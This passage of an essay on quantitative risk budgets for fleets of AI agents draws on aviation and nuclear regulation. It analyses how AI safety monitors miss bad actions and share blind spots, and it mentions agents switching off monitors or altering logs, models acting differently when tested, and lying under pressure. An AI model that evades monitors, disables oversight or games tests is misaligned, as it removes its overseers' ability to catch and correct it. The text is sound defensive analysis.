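1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

If each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, a billion actions give a 63% chance of at least one. The fleet in the running example takes a million actions a month, so it would need 83 years to reach a billion, while a thousand such fleets would need one month.

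The single fleet still has a 1.2% chance of disaster each year. Even at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for 50 years is only 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. The expected number of disasters over that period is 0.5, which might seem a modest budget if the company could pay for each one and continue.

Taleb and colleagues use "ruin" to mean a loss that can't be recovered, like that of a gambler who has no money left to bet. They argue that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, so society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

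If the yearly risk of ruin stays constant, ruin becomes almost certain over enough years, but this isn't true if the risk falls fast enough. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2%. A risk that would be unacceptable permanently may therefore be tolerable during a short trial. Anyone who defends a risk as temporary should say when it will fall and what will reduce it.

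### The low-stakes condition

In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, they care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

Under this condition, developers don't need to anticipate every difficult case. An agent may do badly at unfamiliar work for a while, but developers can retrain it on the new cases, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

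Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total value of the outcome, k the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T.

The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, so it halves each time T quadruples. This kind of guarantee has been proven for some simple learning problems. Christiano has only an informal argument that something similar should hold for neural networks.

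The product ρk is the total damage the system can do before retraining, and the guarantee is useful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose no action by the fleet can lose more than $100. If the company needs a week to notice and correct a fault, the agents will take about 230,000 actions and could lose up to $23 million. With an automatic shutdown that works within an hour, the limit is about $137,000. The company can therefore lower the stakes by limiting how much each action can lose or by reacting faster.

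Sampling estimates how often a fault occurs, which is useful only if the company can tolerate some occurrences. It works well when the stakes are low. If auditors check a random 1% of actions, a repeated fault will occur about 100 times, on average, before they find it. If each occurrence costs $100, the company loses about $10,000 and then fixes the problem. But if each one leaks the whole customer database, the audit has a 99% chance of missing the first leak, and finding it would not bring the data back.

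The condition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control from people. An agent that switches off its monitor may do no immediate damage, but it removes the limit on how long later faults can continue, so companies should treat that action as high-stakes.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. For example, agents might approve thousands of small requests for wider access to a company's systems. Each approval could look reasonable, yet after a year the agents might have access to everything. To catch this, somebody has to review the agents' total access from time to time, as well as individual approvals.

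### Monitors with a shared weakness

Adding more checks can reduce the chance of a disaster, but how much depends on whether the checks fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

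Engineers use the beta-factor model for cases between these extremes. It divides a component's failures into those that affect only that component and those whose cause makes every component in the group fail. The fraction with a shared cause is β. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default for shared failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

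For two monitors that each have a miss rate of m, the joint miss rate is approximately

βm + [(1 − β)m]².

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both monitors fail separately. If each monitor misses 10% of bad actions and half of those misses have a shared cause, both miss the same bad action with probability 0.05 + 0.05², or 5.25%. For independent monitors with the same individual miss rate, the probability would be 1%.

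| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two monitors | Three monitors | Ten monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | one in ten billion |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The joint miss rate can't fall below βm, however many monitors the company adds. If β is 0.5, adding a second monitor nearly halves the misses, but adding eight more barely reduces them further.

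The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every component. According to a handbook from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, nuclear plants have mostly replaced it with models that also allow a shared cause to defeat only some components. The handbook still describes the beta-factor model as useful where data on shared failures are scarce, as they are for AI monitors.

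Yang's measurements come close to the example. He tested five checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Four of the checks were language models, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched dangerous patterns in the action's text. Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both did so in 5.2%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46.

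The fixed rules worked much better as a second check, even though they missed 13.4% of the bad actions on their own, more than either of those models. Only 1.3% of the bad actions got past both the rules and one of the models, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. A company choosing a second monitor should therefore test it on the cases its first monitor misses. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set's miss rate fell by at least a fifth, but any three of the language models would have stopped every bad action that the added rules caught.

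Fixed rules are not a general solution. They missed 53% of the bad actions in a separate set of cases, which were mostly about areas the original rules did not cover. Yang also did not test attackers who adapt, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules appear independent, but they may not be under such an attack.

### How similar are language models' mistakes?

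Several large comparisons suggest that using models from different companies does less to avoid shared weaknesses than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choices would have matched 12.7% and 33% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. (A third comparison, of 20 models rating job applicants, also found strongly correlated errors.)

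Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy even though their measure subtracts the agreement expected just because accurate models are usually right.

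They also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 once they controlled for the accuracy of the judged models. A monitor may therefore be too lenient towards an agent that makes the same kinds of mistake, even if different companies built the two.

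These results are only indirect evidence about monitors. Both teams relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only cases where both models are wrong. A company needs to know how often both models are wrong.

Two later papers measured this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independence would predict fewer than one. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, they are worth about

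n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent judges. Kohli measured an r of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. Many of the questions were ones that people also disagree about, which may make the result worse than it would be for clearly dangerous actions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Weaker open-weight models shared few of these errors. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the panel's value from that of 1.9 independent judges to that of 3.8. A majority vote of the three leading models alone was still more accurate.

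A majority vote can also waste what independence the monitors have. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. For severe actions, blocking whenever any monitor objects may be better, though the false alarms from every monitor then add up.

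Nobody has settled why models fail together. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses to some cases being harder, depending on the method, while Kohli attributed only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on these questions to difficulty. The cause affects the remedy, because a model with different training won't help much with cases that are hard for every model. In the meantime, companies will have to measure how often their own monitors fail together, mostly by testing them on planted cases.

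### The case against weighing costs and benefits

The marginal rule for audits requires an average loss per miss. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that some disasters have no usable average loss. His "dismal theorem" is about climate policy, but the reasoning is general.

If possible outcomes follow a bell curve whose spread is known, extreme disasters are so improbable that they barely affect the average. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty gives the curve a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls much more slowly as the disaster gets bigger. In Weitzman's model, the harm grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected harm has no upper limit. More data helps, but no finite amount removes the problem.

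An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming a largest possible loss, but the answer may then depend mostly on that assumption. A simpler example shows how. Suppose every miss costs at least $1,000, and losses 100 times larger are only ten times rarer. The average cost of a miss is then:

| Largest possible loss | Average cost of a miss |
|---|---|
| $1 million | about $62,000 |
| $1 billion | about $2 million |
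| $1 trillion | about $63 million |

Random audits of the fleet cost about $200,000 for each miss they find. They would be a waste of money in the first row but well worth the money in the second, and a company could not determine which row was right from its records of ordinary incidents. Weitzman allowed an exception where strong prior knowledge limits the total damage, and a spending cap on an agent provides such a limit.

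Taleb and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They measure harm by how long it lasts as well as how bad it is, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm. Any chance of it then outweighs any finite benefit, and cost-benefit analysis no longer applies. They would use this rule only for harm that can spread through a whole society or ecosystem. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is suitable for small-scale nuclear power, because even a serious accident stays fairly local and experts have studied the risks at length. They would apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which is a much more disputed judgement. Much therefore depends on who classifies an activity, because once the rule applies, no benefit can justify the risk.

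### Replies to the argument

Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the dismal theorem depends on special assumptions. The tails have to be very fat, or people have to be extremely averse to risk. The theorem also assumes that the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

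A strong objection to treating any harm as infinite is that every choice has some tiny chance of leading to disaster, so a rule that forbids all such chances forbids everything. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, such as natural variations that the Earth has survived for billions of years. That is sensible, but it means they also need a threshold below which a risk no longer counts.

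Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The basic worry survives Nordhaus's objection, because replacing an infinite loss with an enormous one gives a finite answer that still depends on a number nobody knows. Nordhaus also thought tail events sometimes matter enormously.

His paper also gives a practical test of whether extreme cases matter for a particular decision. A planner deciding how far to build from an earthquake fault can start with the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, the extreme cases don't dominate and the planner can use ordinary methods. If it keeps growing, there is no stable answer. A company can do the same by repeatedly multiplying the worst loss in its budget by ten, assigning each larger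 loss a lower probability, and checking whether the best amount of auditing changes.

Another reply is that zero risk is unattainable. Dung and Mai note that every safety technique depends on things that can fail, such as the people who write the code and the machines that run it. An organisation can't reduce its total risk to zero, but it can remove particular routes to disaster. An agent with no connection to a chemical plant's controls can't open a valve by mistake, although somebody might later connect it.

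Refusing to use an AI agent can also be dangerous. Suppose an agent that repairs security flaws at a water company has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster. Without the agent, attackers have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing the same disaster through an unrepaired flaw. Refusing to use the agent would therefore make the disaster ten times as likely. If the disaster counts as infinitely bad, the expected loss is infinite either way and gives no reason to choose one option over the other. Comparing the probabilities directly favors using the agent.

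These replies refute the case for banning every conceivable risk of ruin, but they don't justify relying on the average. The reasonable position between the two is to set a ceiling on the probability of ruin that a company may not exceed for any amount of ordinary profit. The company can weigh costs and benefits as usual among the options below the ceiling. If every option exceeds it, as might happen at the water company, the company should choose the one with the lowest probability of ruin.

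### Which actions can have a budget of events?

A company can sort its severity classes by estimating the worst loss that would remain if something went wrong:

1. Take the most harm that one action of this kind could plausibly do.
2. Multiply it by the number of such actions that could go wrong before somebody stops them, assuming that every copy of the agent has the same fault and that every monitor misses it.
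3. Subtract only the harm that the company could really repair for the people affected.
4. Compare the result with the largest loss from which the company and those people could recover.

If the remaining loss is smaller, the class can have a budget of events, such as fifteen a month. If it is larger, or nobody can put a limit on it, the class needs a ceiling on the probability of even one event. That ceiling should cover all agents over the whole period, since a low probability per action can add up to a high total.

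| Action | Worst loss that would remain | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files that have a tested backup | Some hours of lost work | Budget of events |
| Refunds of up to $100, with a shutdown within an hour | About $137,000 | Budget of events, if the company can afford it |
| Emailing one customer at a time | Many small embarrassments | Budget of events |
| Exporting the whole customer database | Permanent loss of every customer's privacy | Ceiling on even one |
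| Changing safety settings at a chemical plant | Deaths | Ceiling on even one |
| Switching off the monitor or altering its logs | No clear limit | Ceiling on even one |

The test relies on judgement, especially about what is plausible and what people could recover from. The company should not decide alone what people could recover from, because a loss that it could easily survive may ruin a customer. It should also apply the test to a year's worth of small changes taken together, to cover Christiano's case of a thousand tiny pieces.

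A ceiling is much harder to meet than a budget. Suppose the company accepts a one in 1,000 chance per year that any agent leaks the customer database, and its agents take 120,000 actions a year that could leak it. (These figures are illustrative, but regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have set real ceilings of this kind.) The average chance of a leak per action must then be below one in 120 million. By the rule of three, showing this with random audits would take 360 million audits that find no leak.

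Adding monitors might not be enough either. If one in 10,000 of these actions is an attempted leak, there will be 12 attempts a year, and the monitors must together miss fewer than one in 12,000 attempts. Five independent monitors that each miss 10% of attempts would achieve that. But if half of each monitor's misses have a cause that all the monitors share, no number of monitors would be enough, because they would all miss the same 5% of attempts.

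It is usually better to change what the agents can do. If the database never releases more than 20 records to the agents in an hour, and somebody can stop a leak within that hour, at most 20 records can leak. That is still serious for 20 people, but it may be small enough for a strict budget of events. This works only if the agents can't change the limit.

Some disasters would ruin people far beyond the company that caused them, so limiting each company's risk separately is not enough. If 1,000 companies each accept an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing the same society-wide disaster, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will cause it within a year. This is true even if every company stays within its own limit, so somebody also has to limit their combined risk.

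## Who has put a number on acceptable risk, and how?

Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical limits on the risk of disaster for decades, but AI developers rarely have. xAI, which makes the Grok models, published two numerical limits in August 2025, but its June 2026 framework contains neither. Under the main AI rules in Europe and the United States, large developers are expected to explain how they manage severe risks, but they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

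### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, sorts equipment failures by their worst effect and allows a different rate for each class. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for large airliners:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
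| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity lowers the permitted failure rate by a factor of 100. At the limit for catastrophic failures, a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have a given failure about once every 830 years.

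The FAA requires more proof than a calculation. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough. For complex software, the FAA also relies on "development assurance", a check of how engineers specified, built and tested the system.

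The FAA sets no acceptable failure probability for some emergency equipment. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead, because too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to say how likely each one is. An AI company could do the same for actions whose risk it can't estimate, for example by making it impossible for an agent to change its own permissions.

### How engineers divide a total

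The figure of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde. British regulators wanted the combined risk of catastrophe from all the aircraft's systems to be at most one in 10 million per flight hour. Analysing every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion per flight hour.

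The limit for each type of failure thus rests on a round-number guess at how many ways an aircraft can fail catastrophically. If there were 1,000 ways, each could meet its limit and the total risk would still be ten times too high. An AI company that divided a yearly limit among the ways its agents could cause a disaster would be in a worse position, because agents can act in far more ways than an aircraft part can break.

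Engineers also divide a limit among layers of protection. If a dangerous event happens f times a year, and the layers fail with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the yearly rate of accidents is

f × p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its agents leak a database by one particular route, and expects one attempt a year. If its monitor misses 10% of attempts, a second layer, such as a cap on exports, must fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts. This calculation works only if the two layers do not fail for a shared reason.

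The FAA adds a separate limit for hidden failures, because a backup that has stopped working unnoticed gives no protection. In one of its examples, a hidden fault has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a second failure has a 1 in 4 million chance of happening during a flight. The chance of both is 1 in a billion, but the design still fails the FAA's test because the chance of the hidden fault may not exceed 1 in 1,000. A monitor that has silently stopped working is also a hidden fault, so a company should limit how long its monitor could be down before anyone noticed, as well as its miss rate when it is running.

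### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how one wrong assumption can make a careful system of numerical risk limits fail. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to do this repeatedly, and the crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. American accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the faulty sensor. In the accidents, that fault also set off several other alarms, which distracted the pilots as they tried to work out what was wrong.

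The permitted rate for a major failure is 10,000 times the rate for a catastrophic one. In the fleet of 400 aircraft, that allows 12 major failures a year, but only one catastrophic failure in 830 years. Classifying an MCAS failure as major also meant that the rule against catastrophic single failures did not apply, so MCAS could depend on one sensor. More accurate failure rates for the sensor would not have helped, because the mistake was about how pilots would respond.

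After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It reminded pilots of the correct procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Then a second one crashed. A risk estimate does little good unless the regulator has decided beforehand what it will do if the figure is too high.

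Following an instruction in a 2020 law on aircraft certification, the FAA now emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. AI companies also make assumptions about human responses when they count on people to catch what a monitor misses, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests these assumptions can be very wrong.

### British limits on nuclear risk

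Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets its best-known limits on the risk to each person, rather than on the failure rate of equipment. In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, ONR treats a person's yearly risk of dying of radiation from an accident at a nuclear site as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes these as risks per plant-year, but ONR applies them to one person's risk from all the facilities on a site.

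A limit on individual risk does not control how many people a single accident can kill. If 500 people each faced a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be one death every 20 years, whether they died separately or all at once. ONR therefore has another limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more, and treats a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 as unacceptable. At that rate, an accident with 100 deaths adds one expected death every 1,000 years, so ONR is much stricter about deaths that happen together. A company that limits the chance of harm to each customer could likewise set a much lower limit on the chance of harming thousands of customers at once.

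ONR is revising its principles. It consulted the public until 18 September 2026 and expects the final version in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. In it, ONR also asks for five levels of protection, from preventing faults to emergency response, which should be independent of each other where possible. ONR wants the reliable barriers to come early so that the later ones are needed less often.

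The draft also warns operators against justifying a dangerous period by averaging its risk over a longer one. Averaging could hide a dangerous period in a failure budget too. Suppose the monitor in the running example is switched off for one day in a 30-day month. On average, misses rise from 10 to 13, which is still within the ceiling of 15, even though nobody checked anything that day. A budget therefore needs a rule for such periods as well as a monthly ceiling.

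For accidents that would release the most radiation, ONR says the operator should show either that the accident is physically impossible or that the operator's safety measures make it extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". To show the latter, it needs evidence about the design as well as a low calculated probability.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Most of the regulator's work concerns risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. A risk in this band is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a British government guide, makes the operator responsible for managing the risk.

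An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose 200 workers each face a 1 in 20,000 risk of death per year, and a new barrier would halve it. The barrier would prevent an average of 0.005 deaths a year, a benefit of £10,000 if preventing a death is worth £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the barrier if it cost more than that each year. With a disproportion factor of ten, the operator would have to install it unless it cost more than £100,000 a year.

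The marginal rule for audits told a company to stop where hV = c, with h the chance that an action is bad, V the average damage and c the cost of an audit. ALARP moves the stopping point to

k × hV = c,

where k is the disproportion factor. In the running example, random audits of unflagged actions cost $200,000 for each bad action they find. If k is ten, the company should carry out these audits once an average miss does more than $20,000 of damage. The factor favours the people at risk, who don't share in the savings from less checking, and it also gives some protection against underestimating V.

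The law still requires an operator that reaches 1 in a million to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable, although ONR will not use its own time to press for one. To make this clearer, ONR (2026) proposes to stop calling its figures "targets" and "objectives". The upper figure would remain a "basic safety level", and the lower one would become a "regulatory focus level", which would guide where inspectors concentrate rather than set a goal for operators.

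This distinction matters for AI because a company can easily treat a limit on failures as permission to fail up to that limit. If it may miss fifteen bad actions a month, it has no reason to fix an easily fixed problem that causes three of them, as long as the total stays below the limit. Under ALARP, it would still have to fix the problem.

ALARP's weakness is that it depends on judgement. ONR allows cost-benefit analysis to support a case, but not to be the whole argument or to undermine established good practice. Nuclear engineers can compare a plant with decades of good practice, but developers of AI agents have only a few years of it, so it is harder for an inspector to say which safeguards are reasonably practicable.

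### xAI's two numbers

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

These were measurable limits, which few other developers had published. But meeting them is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would pass. Even a much lower rate of lying would not show that an agent could be trusted with a company's files, since an agent can destroy data without lying. xAI also acknowledged that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

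The limit on restricted questions is tighter but has a similar problem. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer. The harm would then depend on what the answer contained and what the person could do with it. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Unlike the FAA, whose figures are probabilities of the harm itself, xAI did not say how likely such an event would be if a model just met the 1 in 20 limit.

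xAI (2025) kept both limits in the new framework it published in December 2025 to comply with California's law on frontier AI. xAI (2026) included neither limit, nor any other numerical limit on risk, in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. In that version, the company promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin, and to release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

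As written, the newer process is more thorough, because it covers the overall risk as well as each separate one, and lists events that may trigger a new assessment. But outsiders cannot check whether a risk is "acceptable", because xAI has not published the level at which it would become unacceptable. They could have checked whether xAI was following its old rule by running MASK on a Grok model.

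### What other developers have published

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

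None of the developers stated a tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No developer described how it had arrived at its tolerance, and almost none had sought outside guidance on it.

Stelling and colleagues also report that no developer set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit of 1 in 20, which is measurable, although outsiders can't run the internal test it applies to. The study covers only published documents, so a company with careful internal practices could score badly. Its criteria also come from a risk management framework that some of the same researchers had proposed. Neither point affects the main finding, because a company that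 had published a tolerable probability of disaster would be easy to identify.

### What governments require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most detailed official text on acceptable AI risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter must explain how it will decide whether each severe risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

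The Code contains most of the parts of a risk acceptance criterion, but the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore follow it faithfully while one accepted a hundred times as much risk as the other. xAI's public 2026 framework, which uses the Code's terms, describes the whole procedure without giving a figure.

California's SB 53 quantifies the size of a disaster but not its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A one-in-a-million chance of such an incident might or might not count as material. Large developers must publish a framework and, according to Stelling and colleagues, can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it.

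Penalties for breaking promises will encourage companies to make vague ones, unless the law also requires numbers. A company that promises to keep a rate below 1 in 20 can be fined if it measures 1 in 15, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to keep risks "acceptable".

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also work mainly through disclosure. New York will require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. None of these procedural duties sets a tolerable probability of disaster.

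The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Hiring auditors does not limit risk by itself, because they need a standard to judge the company against. If the new standards do not set a tolerable level of risk, auditors can confirm that a company followed its procedures but not that the result was safe enough.

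### Accountability and false precision

Every company's safeguards already imply a tolerance, and the best argument for publishing it is accountability. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can then examine it and notice if the company later weakens it. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates. Readers can see this loss of precision only because the earlier version included a figure.

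The usual objection is that numbers for rare disasters look much more exact than they are. No feasible amount of testing can confirm a rate of one in a billion, so the figure depends on a model of how the system fails, and a wrong model can contribute to disaster, as it did with the 737 MAX. Numbers can also distract people from the danger. ONR warns its inspectors not to get drawn into arguments over refining a calculation until it just meets a target, since a small change in an estimate "does not make an unsafe situation safe". It advises them to take a pessimistic view of the estimate when a plant barely passes.

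This objection is much weaker for common, recoverable failures such as mistaken refunds, which a company can count. For disasters, a number is still useful as a design requirement, even if nobody can verify it afterwards. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, a monitor with a 10% miss rate can't be the only safeguard against an attempt that engineers expect every year. The engineers also have to write down the assumptions behind their calculation, which other people can then challenge. The FAA uses its figures in roughly this way, and it seems the right approach for AI.

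### Limits on capability or limits on risk

Most AI developers set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. For instance, a company might add protections once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. These thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model's abilities before release but cannot directly measure the chance of an attack.

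Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, since it leaves out factors such as how many people want to cause harm. If ten people a year would attempt an attack, and a model gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. Doubling the number of attackers would double the risk, and a better safeguard could halve it again, but neither would change the model's result on a capability test.

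Risk thresholds and capability thresholds work best together. A developer can start with a tolerable risk, estimate how many people would misuse the model and how often the safeguards would fail, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold. It can then test for those capabilities before each release. Without a tolerable risk to start from, nobody can tell whether the capability threshold is too strict or too loose.

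### Absolute ceilings and marginal risk

Several developers judge a model partly by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as the models competitors already offer. Stelling and colleagues found versions of this idea in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk.

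Comparing a model's risk with what is already available makes some sense. If anyone can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, one company's refusal protects few people and may just move customers to a less careful rival. But the baseline rises as new releases add risk. If each of ten successive releases adds 10% to the existing risk, every company can call its own addition modest, yet the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this gradual rise, which a comparison with the latest models would not detect.

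European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. This approach is much safer because it allows no increase in risk, and each improvement raises the standard for the next system. A company that compares itself with its least careful competitor allows risk to rise and the standard to fall. Marginal risk is a reasonable way to choose between options that are all below an absolute ceiling, but it can't replace the ceiling.

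The argument for marginal risk is even weaker for agents. If a company's agent deletes a customer's records, the customer's loss is the same whether or not a competitor's agent might have deleted them too.

### Who should choose the number?

Developers know their own systems best, and they can change an internal limit quickly when a new model behaves differently. If a regulator wrote today's benchmarks into law, they would probably be useless within a year or two. These are good reasons to let developers choose the tests, but they don't show that developers should decide how much danger other people must accept. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard technique that bases a company's risk tolerance on how much it can bear without endangering its own stability. This technique is wrong for setting limits on harm to outsiders because it measures the company's losses instead of theirs.

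Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets the levels of risk it considers unacceptable, while operators may choose their own measures for running the plant, provided they can show how its risk compares with those levels. ONR's limit on accidents with 100 or more deaths comes from the 1990 report of a public inquiry into a proposed power station at Hinkley Point. ONR is now waiting for a government panel on how much nuclear risk is tolerable before it updates its framework.

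A similar division would suit AI. Companies could set their own budgets for losses they can repair and pay for, such as mistaken refunds. A regulator would set the limit for disasters that harm people outside the company, and each developer would have to show how its safeguards met that limit.

The regulator would also have to divide the ceiling among developers, as the British authorities divided Concorde's total among its possible failures. If the public accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a given disaster, and ten developers could cause it, each could have a limit of 1 in 10,000. If an eleventh developer appeared, the regulator would have to shrink everyone's share or ask the public to accept more risk, and no company can make that decision alone.

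## How would one write a budget for a fleet of agents?

To write a budget, a company sorts the fleet's actions by how much harm a failure could do and sets a ceiling on failures for each class. It also commits to particular checks and to a response if failures exceed the ceiling. The example here uses the same fleet as before, which takes 1,000,000 actions a month, 100 of them bad, with a monitor that misses ten of the bad ones. The figures are illustrative, and a real company would have to replace nearly all of them with its own.

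### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

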